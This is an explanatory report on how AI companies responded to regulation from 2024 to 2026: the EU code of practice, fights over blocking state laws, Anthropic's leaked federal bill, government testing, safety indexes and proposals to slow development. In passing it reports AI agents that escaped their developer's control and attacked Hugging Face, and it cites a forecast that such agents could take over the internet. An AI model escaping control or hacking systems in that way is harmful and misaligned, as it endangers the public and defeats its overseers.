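European Union law already imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, gives these companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Developers of the most capable models who follow its safety chapter must assess severe risks, set limits on the risks they will accept, use outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. A company that breaks the underlying law risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its present revenue rate.

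OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the code in full. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law.

Signing the code is limited evidence that a company welcomes regulation. Meta, which did not sign, must obey the law anyway, and the companies that signed got a simpler way to satisfy regulators in a large market. Google signed while warning that the law and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. Companies also influenced the law before they agreed to follow it. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the previous year not to classify general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as high-risk. The final law applied most of the strict high-risk duties to particular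 uses of AI and created a separate, lighter set for general-purpose models.

### Attempts to block state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon urged the Senate to agree, the *Financial Times* reported. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield labs from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the ban in *The New York Times* and called it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

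Part of this disagreement then moved into elections. The political group Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna personally gave $25 million of that, according to federal filings. OpenAI itself did not contribute. One of the group's main targets was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set aside $65 million for its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

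Anthropic's donation was small for a company that raised $30 billion the same week, but it put the company in conflict with a White House that wanted fewer state laws, a conflict most of its competitors avoided. Critics see the spending as self-serving. 凤凰网 quotes people who asked why the head of a private company should be designing American law and suspected that Amodei wanted to suppress freely downloadable models that compete with his. The suspicion fits the pessimistic argument, but it is less convincing because the laws Anthropic supported exempt smaller companies.

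In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to override state AI laws unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Around the same time, Amodei wrote that the transparency laws he had supported were "not enough". Four months later, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress.

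### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Under the leaked draft, stopping a dangerous model would have worked roughly like this:

1. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
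3. To block the model, the department would have to ask a federal court and make its own detailed case.
4. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The government could win only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

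Fifty deaths is a low threshold for people who worry about extinction. The word "imminent" would probably cause more trouble. If evaluators thought a model had a 2% chance of escaping control within two years and killing a million people, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths, but a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would use outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model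 because of catastrophic risk, and gave the Department of Commerce no power to set stricter standards later. Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. Hashim still found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on labs' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

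An Anthropic spokesperson at first confirmed the draft to reporters and defended its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that within days Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company would revise the section on state laws. Cimino described the text as a translation of existing proposals that a few congressional offices had asked to see, and said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for.

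Amodei said in December that he had never read the text. He took responsibility for presenting it as if it were a finished bill and for making it override too many state laws, and said he would have read every word twice if Anthropic had been trying to pass it. By then he wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to the translation of his post in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026).

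Fear of this particular government may explain the draft better than greed does. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic early in the year. In June the US government also took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want a judge between itself and the executive branch. But a safeguard against a vindictive official also protects a careless lab from a conscientious official, so Anthropic had to choose whether to guard against the government's mistakes or the labs', and it chose the government's.

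### Access for government testers and outside evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US government's AI safety institute test major models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested new versions of both companies' models before launch. In 2025 the two labs also tested each other's public models and published the results, including some unflattering ones.

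Other companies were less open in the same period. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later. The delay led 60 British politicians to accuse Google of breaking a promise it made at the Seoul summit. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the company.

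The US government asked more of AI labs in 2026, but made compliance voluntary. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. President Trump cancelled the signing in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (Fortune, 2026). After pushback from industry, he signed a version with a 30-day limit in June (PPC Land). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the resulting test program with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August.

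On September 29, companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", promising internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted six signatories, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* named Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them. Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia also took part in the White House meeting.

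Meta and xAI also signed the accord, so signing it does not distinguish companies with a safety purpose from the rest. The voluntary rules that biotechnology companies followed in the 1970s at least specified what counted as a safe laboratory. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The AI Safety Index gives a rougher comparison of the companies over many kinds of conduct. For its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Companies could add to this by answering a survey. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth about 4 points and an F is worth 0:

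| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |

The index did not cover Microsoft. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places, which gives the hopeful argument some support. But xAI got a D, even though its founder, Musk, had also long feared AI. The experts also judged companies on concerns that these founders shared. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against racing to build superintelligence. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and another, Max Tegmark, signed the 2026 statement against the company.

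Another index, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, ranked companies very differently. It scored them out of 100 for what they disclosed about their models' data, training, computing power and use. IBM came first with 95, while Anthropic got 46, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. IBM was not founded out of fear of AI, but it sells models to businesses that want to know what they are buying.

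### Proposals to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing frontier AI development. Each lab would accept embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

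Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He argued that researchers could now learn a lot from the models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported him by the evening of the day he published. Parekh also counted Microsoft's Satya Nadella in favor. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies were competing to use, had disagreed two days earlier.

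Voicing public support required little, and the plan suited the company that proposed it, because the leader stays ahead if every lab slows down by the same amount. Amodei wrote that pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier*, agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially with the leading company guiding it. His objection applies most strongly to an agreement among labs, but Amodei also wanted governments to require embedded evaluators, which would bind Anthropic as well.

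American antitrust law was an obstacle to such an agreement. Competitors may not agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less, and judges are reluctant to excuse a deal like this even if it serves another good purpose. A joint delay could look like such a deal because it would let labs keep selling old models while spending less on new ones, although it would also reduce the danger. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

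On September 18, less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had agreed, since rivals may independently say or do the same thing. Even a weak case gives lawyers a reason to tell executives to stop talking to one another. Labs could also use the lawsuit as an excuse not to coordinate, so the request for a waiver is modest evidence that Anthropic wanted the talks to happen.

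In his November essay, Amodei turned from agreements among companies to law, and named five elements that a federal bill should contain:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI;
- power to hold back development when safety measures have not kept up.

He still opposed stopping or pausing AI altogether. The limit on self-improvement would work through waiting periods, according to 凤凰网科技, and the last element could delay or prevent a release. Anthropic had already begun to use AI to help build its next models, so a real waiting period would probably burden it more than any rule it had supported before, and would burden its rivals too.

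In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought a bill had better prospects once Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House might resist. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) found little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. Bullock, the LawAI critic, replied that the company's leaders had always been good at saying reasonable things about legislation, and that people should now judge them by their actions. This criticism provoked Amodei's long defense in December, in which he promised to take part personally in the coming months of lobbying.

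### The Federal Trade Commission and California's suit

Public authorities acted without waiting for new laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios, Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

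An investigation of this kind makes a lab's safety promises matter legally, since a company that exaggerates its precautions may be deceiving its customers. This could make labs more honest, but it could also lead them to promise less, because a company that never published a safety framework has fewer statements for investigators to check.

California used a similar approach on November 16, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the escaped agents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) describes allegations that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive.

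*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that matters most for judging openness, that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigations. No court has ruled on the state's claims. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so if Bonta is right, it was more open with an evaluator it had chosen than with an authority that could punish it. Founders who trust their own motives might well behave this way, but so might any company whose lawyers expect to be sued.

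### Whether founding purpose predicts conduct

The table compares the six companies' businesses with their responses to the two proposals on which they differed most.

| Company | Main business | SB 1047 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Selling AI, mostly to businesses | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Signed |
| OpenAI | Selling AI to consumers and businesses | Opposed | Signed |
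| Google, which owns DeepMind | Advertising and cloud services | Opposed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Its trade group opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Advertising | Opposed | Refused |
| xAI | Chatbot subscriptions and a social network | Musk supported | Signed the safety chapter only |

Founding purpose does not determine how a lab responds to outside rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded out of concern for safety, but on SB 1047 and on blocking state laws, OpenAI behaved much more like Google and Microsoft. A founder's fear of AI can also affect what he says about a bill without changing how his company works. Elon Musk had warned about AI for a decade and supported SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed, but his company xAI released a leading model without a safety report.

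A company's size is an even poorer guide to how it responds to outside rules. Microsoft and Meta are both enormous, but Microsoft signed the European code and Meta refused. Business model is a better guide. Companies that sell to large businesses and governments need to look reliable, and Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed. Meta gave its models away and could not recall them, so rules about shutting models down or being held responsible for their misuse threatened it more than the others.

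Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and paid for a campaign against Leading the Future. Its business model cannot easily explain these choices, since Microsoft sells to the same kinds of customers and wanted the ban. Anthropic's purpose, or the employees that purpose attracted, probably made some difference. A reputation for safety also helps Anthropic sell, but the company could have kept most of that benefit without angering the White House.

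The labs differ less on rules that could stop a launch. In 2024 Anthropic asked for less state power to act before a disaster, in 2025 it criticized the first version of New York's law, and in 2026 it circulated a bill that would have made models hard to block. Its November proposals would instead make it easier to stop a launch, and would be a heavy burden on the company if Congress passed strong versions of them. The amendments Anthropic seeks in 2027, particularly on waiting periods and on who can order a delay, will be better evidence of its position than the essay.
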